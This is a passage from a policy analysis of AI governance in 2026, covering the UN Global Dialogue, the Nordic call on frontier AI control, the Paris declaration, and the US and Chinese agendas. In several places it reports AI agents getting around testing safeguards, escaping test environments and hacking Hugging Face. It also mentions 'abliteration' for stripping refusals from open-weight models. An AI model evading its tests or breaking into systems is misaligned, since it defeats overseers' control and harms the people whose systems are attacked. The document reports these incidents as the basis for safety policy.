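| Area in the resolution | Cluster in Geneva | Nearest statement among the four convergences |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Third | None of its own; the first mentions weighing opportunities against risks |
| Capacity gaps | Second | The second, on investment, skills and cooperation |
| Social, economic and cultural implications | First | The first, on AI's promise and wide implications |
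| Interoperability | Third | The fourth, which mentions "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Human rights | Fourth | The third, with an emphasis on children |
| Transparency, accountability and oversight | Fourth | None |
| Open-source software, data and models | Second | None by name; the second mentions access to technologies |

None of the co-chairs' four statements of convergence is devoted to safety, which most groups outside government had ranked first. The statements do not mention testing frontier models, thresholds or loss of control. The co-chairs heard nearly three hours of discussion on safety, so the most likely explanation is that delegations agreed on too little for them to report a convergence.

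The convergence on human rights is also weaker than it looks. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The speeches were short, and all these countries had accepted a resolution that listed human rights, so the omissions do not show opposition. But they do suggest that many governments would not put human rights near the top of the list.

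In November, de Mooij quoted the summary on the disagreement over scope, priorities and institutional forms. These are most of the issues a shared plan would have to settle.

None of the four convergences sets out a sequence, a deadline or a list of texts to negotiate. If the 24-month plan by Camelli and de Mooij had started in January 2026, governments would have endorsed its six annexes as headings by the time they met in Geneva. The convergences contain no such endorsement. The three phases Tammsaar described at an event recorded by the Global Network Initiative were stages in running a conference: preparation, the meeting itself, and then the summary and follow-up.

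Civil society groups had hoped for a firmer outcome. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs' stewardship and welcomes the Dialogue as a beginning. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes its requests, one of which was that the summary include "red lines" against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of these red lines appears among the convergences. The last two also come close to military uses, which the resolution puts outside the Dialogue's remit.

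### Whether Geneva supplied a roadmap

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay co-led the safety discussion and see the result more favourably. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they wrote that Geneva "handed us the roadmap". They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. They accept that the UN cannot deliver all of this soon, and propose "no regret" steps it could take at once.

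They would begin with a formal channel from the Panel to the diplomats before May 2027, because scientists and negotiators work separately. Part of that channel already exists, since the Panel presents to the Dialogue and briefs the Assembly. But Bogantes Zamora and Finlay have found a gap. The resolution tells the second pair of co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions when they consult governments on priorities, but it does not mention the Panel's reports. The co-chairs could close the gap without a new resolution by inviting Panel members to open each round of consultations.

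A common baseline for safety would come next, built from documents such as the OECD principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, companies' safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and existing technical standards. Each country could then see the current minimum and decide what to add. Reusing these texts would save years of drafting, but it would also carry over the complaint that most of the global South had no part in drafting them. The UNESCO recommendation is the exception, because all of that agency's member states adopted it. A baseline that started with it and drew technical detail from the other texts would probably meet less resistance.

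The last request is for a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The list of four travel donors is enough to justify a fund. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay pair it with a few cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries supervise trials of the same product. Financial regulators already do this through the Global Financial Innovation Network, and a small group of willing countries could start a sandbox without waiting for the rest.

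These proposals are sensible and none depends on a treaty, but they are still some way short of a roadmap. Only the channel to the Panel has a deadline (it should be ready by May), and no step depends on another being finished first. The proposals are also recommendations from two of the participants. The closest thing to a dated goal in Geneva was Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House explains how coalitions of states could achieve it with shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages.

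The UN held the "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a plenary session, but Chatham House treats it as a way of working, in which the UN links smaller coalitions and each advances the subject its members care about. One group might pool computing power while another agreed on how to watermark synthetic images. This would avoid gridlock, and nobody would need to settle a single order of work for all 193 states. The order would depend on which coalitions found money and members first. Chatham House adds that the approach cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and that poorly managed coalitions could add to fragmentation.

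De Mooij is more cautious than he was in January. In his September article for the Center on International Cooperation, he says the difficulty with universal membership is getting all countries "beyond the lowest common denominator". He hopes diplomats will use the months between meetings to turn broad participation into a common political understanding. His account fits the four convergences better than the claim that Geneva supplied a roadmap does, because most governments could sign all four without changing a policy.

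The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! would instead start with universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it. They see this as the one recurring theme that fits the UN's development work and could produce commitments. The co-chairs' summary partly supports them. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes the summary's emphasis on moving beyond access, so that developing countries can also build, shape and govern AI. That is a larger and more expensive aim than providing subscriptions to foreign models.

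### What the second Dialogue has to produce

Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, who became co-chairs on 16 October 2026, will lead the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. They have six and a half months to prepare, compared with eight for Geneva, and their job is harder. As in Geneva, the co-chairs must write a summary, but they must also get governments to reach the common understandings on priorities that the resolution calls for. Those understandings then go to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact.

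The resolution leaves open whether the understandings need consensus or a majority, how long they should be, whether the Assembly has to act on them, and whether the consultations come before or after the New York meeting. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay write as though the main work has to happen by May. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the summaries from both Geneva and New York to feed into the consultations, which would put at least the last round after the New York meeting.

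The difference matters because the review has no fixed date. The resolution schedules it only for some time during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. De Mooij expects it that month, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations expected it between October 2027 and August 2028. The first co-chairs took two months to publish their summary. If Williams and Cha take as long, theirs will appear in early July 2027, and a September review would leave governments about two months, in the middle of summer, to agree on priorities. A review in 2028 would make the later sequence workable. It is therefore safer to open consultations early and use the May meeting to test a draft list.

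Before then, the co-chairs also have to choose themes, open a new round of written submissions and hold regional consultations, and the UN has to find money for delegates' travel. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the meeting, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The report would be more useful if the Panel published it, or at least some thematic briefs, before the co-chairs settled the themes. Guterres's term as Secretary-General also ends during this period, at the end of 2026. Chatham House points out that his successor cannot abolish a forum that the Assembly created, but could give it less attention.

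The review could lead member states to renew or close the two UN bodies. They could also give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or begin work on a legal instrument, two possibilities the Council on Foreign Relations raises. A clear list of priorities would help supporters of either possibility, because governments rarely open negotiations without some idea of the subject.

### Collecting priorities and ranking them

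The first cycle collected views well. Governments ranked capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first, but the cycle had no procedure for choosing between these rankings. The co-chairs, two ambassadors, had the power to order the topics, but they needed every delegation to stay, and they would probably have lost a large group's cooperation if they had openly demoted its main concern.

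A universal forum can raise a subject's priority when few governments expect to lose anything by agreeing to it, as with child protection. De Mooij notes that child protection stood out among the themes in the summary, and Guterres gave it a pledge of its own. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments the G7 made on child safety that summer. Some governments have more to lose from a common threshold for testing frontier models, which would put duties on companies in a few countries, or from a global fund that they would have to pay into. The safety-first camp most wants the threshold and the capacity-first camp most wants the fund, but the Geneva format gave neither a reason to trade with the other.

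It would be unfair to call this a failure after one meeting, because the UN had said the July session was meant to lay a foundation, and the second pair of co-chairs is responsible for agreeing on priorities. The subject is also getting plenty of attention. De Mooij reported for the Center on International Cooperation that 128 of the 194 speakers in the Assembly's general debate raised AI in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

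The co-chairs, Williams and Cha, could formally satisfy the resolution by listing all seven areas as priorities. A shorter list would be more useful but much harder to agree on. Governments whose subject was left out would ask when it would be addressed, and the co-chairs would need to offer them a date or a condition, which would be the start of a roadmap.

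## The coalition calls of September and November 2026

On 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland led a group of governments in publishing a short statement on keeping the most capable AI models under human control. This was almost four weeks before the second pair of co-chairs took over the Global Dialogue. Seven weeks after the statement, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought a smaller group of states together with AI companies behind a longer declaration. Both texts put safety first, which the governments that wrote to the Global Dialogue had not done.

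### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Støre explained his reasons to the Norwegian news agency NTB a few days before the launch. He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried the interview on 16 September and reported that he was already in close contact with leaders abroad. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development.

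The comparison with arms makers explains why Støre acted, but it also shows the limits of his power. A government can halt a weapons factory on its own territory, but Norway cannot halt a laboratory in California, so Støre and Stubb had to make requests rather than give orders.

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, which fits the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The leaders then make three requests:

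- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
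- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders address their request for mandatory testing to the companies themselves, although testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Several of the signatories could pass domestic laws requiring tests, as the European Union has done for some models, but the call does not commit any of them to legislate.

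The request on access is narrow. It includes help for poorer countries to judge whether a model is safe, but not computing power or general training. The preamble says only that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in who benefits from AI.

### Who signed in September

The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether one counts leaders or countries. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the press release for the launch, reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission rather than a country. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then, or 21 is the number of leaders who signed for a country. The call stayed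 open for endorsement, and Komaitis later put the total at more than 30 countries.

The 20 countries at launch were:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **The Gulf:** Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Türkiye

Heads of state or government signed for most of the signatories, while foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No country in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent.

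### A list that could become a sequence

The call numbers its requests but sets no dates, and none has to be met before another. The order roughly follows how quickly each group could act. A company can change its testing policy in weeks, governments usually need months or years to agree on a standard, and a new international institution would probably take even longer to set up.

Some of the requests do depend on others, though. States cannot meet when a model crosses a threshold until they have agreed how to measure whether it has, and the people doing the measuring need access to the model. This would support the order in which the leaders list their requests, except that governments must first decide who counts as a "qualified" evaluator and what a company must test for. A working sequence would therefore start in the middle of the list. Governments would agree on tests and recognise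 evaluators, then require companies to use them, and then decide whether they need an institution to compare the results.

The call also asks governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, but it would let the new institution set standards too. The institution might take over the earlier work, approve it or start again. A roadmap would have to specify which, because a company is unlikely to spend heavily on meeting a standard that another body may soon replace.

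The leaders did choose the subject. They left out elections, public administration and most of the other matters that Camelli and de Mooij wanted in a single package. That makes the call easier to act on than that package, but it also gives governments concerned mainly with jobs or computing power little reason to sign. The proposed institution is the most ambitious item and the most weakly worded, since UN members need only "explore" it. Komaitis, who prefers a network of specialised bodies, still objected to it.

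### Carney's technology stability body

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, signed the September call and later the Paris declaration. He has also proposed a technology stability body. In November he was still warning about the lack of global AI governance, as Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reported.

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, with a small secretariat in Basel. The board watches for risks that could spread from one country's banks to another's, coordinates the committees that write detailed financial standards, and has its members review one another's progress. Its decisions have no legal force,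 and countries follow them mostly because the other members are watching and investors notice who falls behind.

A similar body for AI would seat regulators and testing institutes instead of central banks. It could convene governments quickly when a model showed a dangerous ability, which is one of the three functions in the September call. It could also press its members to apply standards that existing organisations had written. Verification would be harder. The Financial Stability Board manages without inspectors because its members had banking supervisors with legal powers long before the board existed. Few countries have an equivalent for AI, so the new body would have to wait for its members to create one or do the inspecting itself.

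The other difficulty is membership. The Financial Stability Board includes both the United States and China, and it would be of little use without them. It also grew out of the G20, where the United States opposes new AI oversight bodies. The G20 is the natural place for Carney to start, and it may be more open to the idea under Britain's presidency. According to Stanciuc, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. A smaller group could start the body earlier and leave seats for others, but until they joined, it would mainly coordinate countries that buy frontier models.

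### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Macron held his meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, and many participants joined by video. The meeting followed a discussion between government leaders and the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in Évian in June. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names eight countries besides France whose leaders took part: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The UN and the OECD sent representatives, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part.

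#### Two lists of signatories

Official sources differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine.

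According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated, so the three could have joined overnight. But the Dutch list exactly matches the nine governments that attended, so somebody may have copied the attendance list by mistake. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six on the evening of 10 November, so six is the safer figure for the launch.

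Both company lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The only difference is that the Canadian list adds Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the same declaration four months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China. The Canadian page also names four research and campaign groups as signatories, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

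The wording also differs slightly. The signatories list areas where they want "tangible and immediate results", and the Dutch version includes verification but the Canadian version does not. This small difference matters because verification usually means letting an outsider check a developer's statements.

#### What they promised

The declaration has three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and warnings. On evaluation, the signatories promise to build on existing frameworks to create a common one for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they single out are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and risk assessments. If they did this, an official in a country without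 a testing institute could compare models from different companies without testing them.

Under the heading of responsibility, signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Because this promise depends on national law, its strength will vary by country. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already allows outside testing on its own terms could probably comply without changing anything.

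Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most useful addition to the September call, which asks for tests before release. OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, so a rule that applies only at release might have come too late. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signatories acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", which alters such a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they promise no specific remedy.

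The declaration calls rapid alert systems "essential", but in the detailed wording signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that they classify incidents in the same way and promptly share information about serious cyberattacks, losses of control and early signs of severe harm. The declaration does not say how serious an incident must be to require a report, how many hours a company has to report it, or who receives the report. Governments promise more firmly that whistleblowers will have secure channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

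| Subject | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation where appropriate, on existing terms |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Common classification and timely sharing through existing arrangements |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers able to stop models they control, including in training |
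| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Help for other countries | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Evaluation methods and results that are easier to compare and obtain |
| International body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and convening states | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
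| Deadlines | None | None |

The Paris text is more detailed than the September call but weaker on testing and institutions, most likely because companies had to sign it. Leaders can use the word "mandatory" freely in a request to absent companies, but companies will read every clause before they sign. The French AI safety centre CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, but the companies did accept a public commitment on internal use, which campaigners can now quote back to them.

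#### Who does the next piece of work

The declaration sets no deadline, creates no body and assigns no one to host the repository. The signatories promise to establish a "structured framework for cooperation" without saying who will draft it or when they will meet again.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the network of AI safety institutes is now called, comes closest to being a responsible organisation. The signatories cannot instruct it, though they recognise that it can help to make test results comparable. Giving it the task would widen the group, because its founding members included the United States, Kenya and Singapore, none of which signed in Paris.

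A more definite follow-up came from Norway, which chairs the digital cooperation of the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier safety will be Norway's main priority. All eight countries in the group except Lithuania and Sweden had signed the September call at launch. As chair, Norway can put a common incident form or shared training for evaluators on the agenda of a meeting that will take place anyway. None of the eight is home to a leading frontier developer, so any results would mostly concern preparedness.

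### Why middle powers might set the agenda

A coalition's clearest advantage is speed. Five days after Støre's interview appeared, leaders from 20 countries had signed a common text. Two months after Geneva, the UN had yet to start consultations on its priorities. A coalition can begin with governments that already agree and let others join later, so no single objector can stop it.

However, the September signatories did not have to change a law, pay into a fund or accept an inspection. A statement that required these things would have taken longer and attracted fewer names. Their speed is good evidence that middle powers can put a subject in front of other governments, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could negotiate a rule.

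Early signs suggest that the Norwegian and Finnish call is drawing attention. Of the governments Stanciuc listed as absent in September, France hosted the November meeting, Britain and Japan attended, and the United States sent its Treasury Secretary. The Paris declaration cites the call among the efforts it builds on. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the July attack had alarmed many governments and France had been working on the subject since the Évian summit, but the call did give them a text to refer to.

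Middle powers also bear risks they did not create. A cyberattack by an AI agent can hit a hospital in Tallinn as easily as one in Texas, and the Estonian government would have to deal with it. This is a good reason for middle powers to have a say, but it applies equally to Bolivia and Bangladesh. Camelli and de Mooij start from the same fact and conclude that the UN should lead. Exposure to risk alone therefore doesn't show that these 20 countries should draft the agenda.

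A better argument for this group is its markets and expertise, which few other groups of countries outside the United States and China could match. Companies want to sell in Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, and the European Union can make safety tests a condition of selling to its roughly 450 million people. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Canada has Bengio and a long record in AI research.

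### They do not control the frontier

The most obvious objection is that none of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer. They could agree on an excellent threshold and still have no way to tell whether an American or Chinese lab's model had crossed it.

Supporters can reply that the Paris declaration avoided part of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted commitments that their own government had not signed, because a company doesn't need Washington's permission to make promises to foreign governments. But Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did may fear falling behind if they delay a model for extra tests. No signatory can enforce these promises, so they also depend on each company's willingness to keep them.

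Market access is a more forceful tool, but it works mainly at the point of sale. A regulator in Madrid can refuse to allow an untested product, but has much less influence over a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. The July incident happened before any sale. Companies may also withhold products in response to regulation. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules. A government that sets conditions has to be willing to go without the product for a while, which becomes harder as more of its businesses depend on AI.

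Control of the machines that make chips gives leverage over an earlier stage, the computing power needed for training. But if the Dutch government used that leverage, it would risk harming a major industry and quarrelling with its main ally, and neither declaration mentions chips. Middle powers therefore have enough leverage to ask for tests of products they buy, but probably too little to impose limits on what happens inside a laboratory.

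### A mostly European group

The September group could also struggle to speak for countries outside Europe. Eleven of the 20 launch countries were European, not counting Türkiye, and the later, larger group was also mostly European. Governments that had no part in writing the OECD principles or the G7 code may see this as another finished text they are being invited to sign.

The usual answer is to point to Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Their signatures have some value because the four differ in political system and income, and each has influence in its own region. A purely Western club would have found it hard to get all four. Kenya and South Africa also signed a text that puts safety first, so rich and poor countries are not as neatly divided as the submissions to the UN suggest.

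But these four were hardly outsiders. Kenya, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and South Africa had endorsed the G20 principles in 2019. None was among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body counted as left out. In November, however, none of the four took part in the Paris meeting or appeared on either list of signatories. Bahrain and Sierra Leone attended, and Sierra Leone may have signed. The detailed promises therefore came from a narrower group than the general ones.

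Later decisions could fix this more easily than a better speech about inclusion could. Kenya or Singapore could host the next meeting and draft its agenda, and the repository of test results could open first to countries without a testing institute. Adding computing power or training would help more, but neither text sets aside money for it.

### Leverage before rules

The policy analyst Anton Leicht objects to the sequence, arguing that middle powers should seek economic leverage before safety rules. A country that supplies something the leading AI powers need can bargain over how they behave, while one that only buys their products can do little more than appeal to them. On this view, a safety declaration comes too early and takes political attention that governments should devote to building leverage.

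The Paris text gives this argument some support. Where companies had to give something up, as with independent testing, its wording leaves them a lot of discretion. A coalition with more to offer or withhold might have obtained a date or a fixed standard.

One reply is that governments can do both at once. On 2 December, three weeks after the declaration, France announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research on "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). According to Nordic Defence Sector, the Nordic and Baltic ministers likewise paired Norway's safety priority with a joint statement about their dependence on a few digital providers. These are still announcements, and research at home gives governments leverage only if it produces something that American or Chinese companies cannot easily get elsewhere. That could take many years and may never happen.

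The delay is the main weakness in putting leverage first. The incidents that prompted the September call had already happened, and some of the remedies don't require much bargaining power. Companies and governments both gain from hearing early about a new kind of attack, so they have a reason to agree on a common incident form now. Whistleblower channels need only domestic law, and a government can train its own evaluators without anyone else's agreement. Mandatory access to unreleased models takes more bargaining power, because a developer gives up secrecy and time and gets little in return. Leicht's order looks right for that remedy, and middle powers would do well to build their bargaining position while they take the easier steps.

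## The United States and China as agenda-setters

The United States and China are both absent from the September call and the Paris declaration. Each leads its own coalition, and since September 2026 they have also had an AI dialogue with each other. Their choice of topics matters because they own so much of the hardware. Brookings cites an estimate by the UN's Scientific Panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

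### The American position

President Donald Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan calls for exporting American chips, models and software to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It criticizes the UN, the OECD, the G7 and similar forums for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct.

American officials kept to this line in 2026. In Geneva in July, Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The United States took part in that meeting only at working level. Michael Kratsios later went further, warning the Security Council against a drift toward global governance. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump himself opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global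 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The administration does want to see powerful models early. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the administration is seeking roughly what was asked of American companies in the September call, but without obliging them to comply or involving other governments.

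Washington's preferred forum is Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He also said governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity rather than as something to restrict. Ten partners joined at the group's second summit in June, bringing the total to 24, and 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement on AI opportunity.

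The projects are practical and fairly small. IANS's *AI security* (2026) lists a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, an economic security zone in the Philippines, and "Pax Pass", a $50 million package to help Panama track and speed up shipments of AI hardware. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported a further declaration by the United States and nine partners and a proposed $250 million fund, though it was unclear who would pay and who would monitor the results. None of these projects addresses the safety of frontier models.

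### The Chinese position

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. Just Security notes that it came out through the World AI Conference in Shanghai instead of directly from the government, and treats it more as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading than as a detailed programme. Its 13 points begin with opportunity, innovation and the use of AI in industry, and safety governance is the tenth. The plan backs the UN as the main channel for AI governance and supports the two bodies the General Assembly was about to create.

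Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that at the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that might have its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founding members.

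Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as calling WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South". He promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. The number is modest for so many countries, but the offer is specific and addresses the subject that governments ranked first in their submissions to the UN.

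WAICO's relationship with the UN is awkward. WAICO's members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Guterres attended the signing. But WAICO is an independent organisation with its own headquarters, and China Economic Review describes it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. Beijing can therefore praise the UN as the main channel and still use WAICO if the Global Dialogue disappoints it.

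WAICO has made few commitments so far. Participants in a Brookings discussion a week after the signing noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about appearances than substance. Some suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If they are right, WAICO should be judged by whether it offers its members more than the models they can already download.

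### What the summer summits put first

Four meetings in five weeks showed what different hosts do with control of an agenda.

| Meeting in 2026 | Who set the agenda | What came first | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Évian, 15–17 June | France | Child safety, supply chains and infrastructure | Nine declarations, with no reference to the Hiroshima process |
| Pax Silica, Washington, 25–26 June | US State Department | Growth and secure supply chains | Ten new partners and a 35-country statement |
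| Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | Two UN co-chairs | Opportunities and capacity | A summary by the co-chairs |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | Chinese government | Development and access | WAICO and a pledge of training places |

The American and Chinese meetings had more in common than the two governments' rhetoric suggests. Each host began with economic development and offered practical help to countries that joined. But Washington invited "trusted partners" into a supply chain built around American technology, while Beijing presented itself as helping countries build their own capacity. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* had drawn a similar contrast between the two countries' 2025 plans, with China using the language of sovereignty and multilateral forums and the United States relying on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. Kazakhstan's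 inclusion in Pax Silica suggests that minerals now matter at least as much as democracy in Washington's choice of partners.

Neither coalition began with frontier safety. A country that followed either leader's public agenda would have taken up the concerns raised in the September call late or not at all.

Smaller governments took part in more than one of the forums, which are useful to them for different things. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June. In July, an ambassador from one of them co-chaired the Global Dialogue, and a minister from the other co-led its discussion of safety. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within three weeks, and also signed the September call.

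The State Department seems to want to stop countries from joining both American and Chinese initiatives. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported on a draft letter warning signatories of the American statements that they could not also join China's framework. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) says the purpose is to limit China's access to the resources it needs for advanced AI. If Washington enforced such a rule, a shared plan would be harder to reach even where both coalitions want the same thing, because countries would have to leave one group's work to join the other's.

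Pax Silica may offer too little for that threat to work. The participants at Brookings questioned what members gained from an initiative with no public framework or roadmap. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models that were cheaper or easier to get.

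### Talks between the two governments

Before Trump returned to office, the two governments held one formal round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the two governments dealt with AI mostly as a trade problem, in disputes over chips and export controls.

That changed when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the two countries' approach to AI issues more pragmatic. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that month that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

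The first AI dialogue of this new phase took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. A few days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that Washington was open to discussing shared risks. China's commerce ministry confirmed afterwards that the dialogue was part of the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement makes some sense on the American side, because the Treasury leads on trade with China and is also one of the agencies in charge of the June executive order. But it makes the AI talks depend on the state of the trade talks.

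Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments' accounts of the agreement differ in wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House version calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and describes a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But most researchers use the term for AI that far surpasses humans, which no incident has yet involved. An official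 could use that ambiguity to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure.

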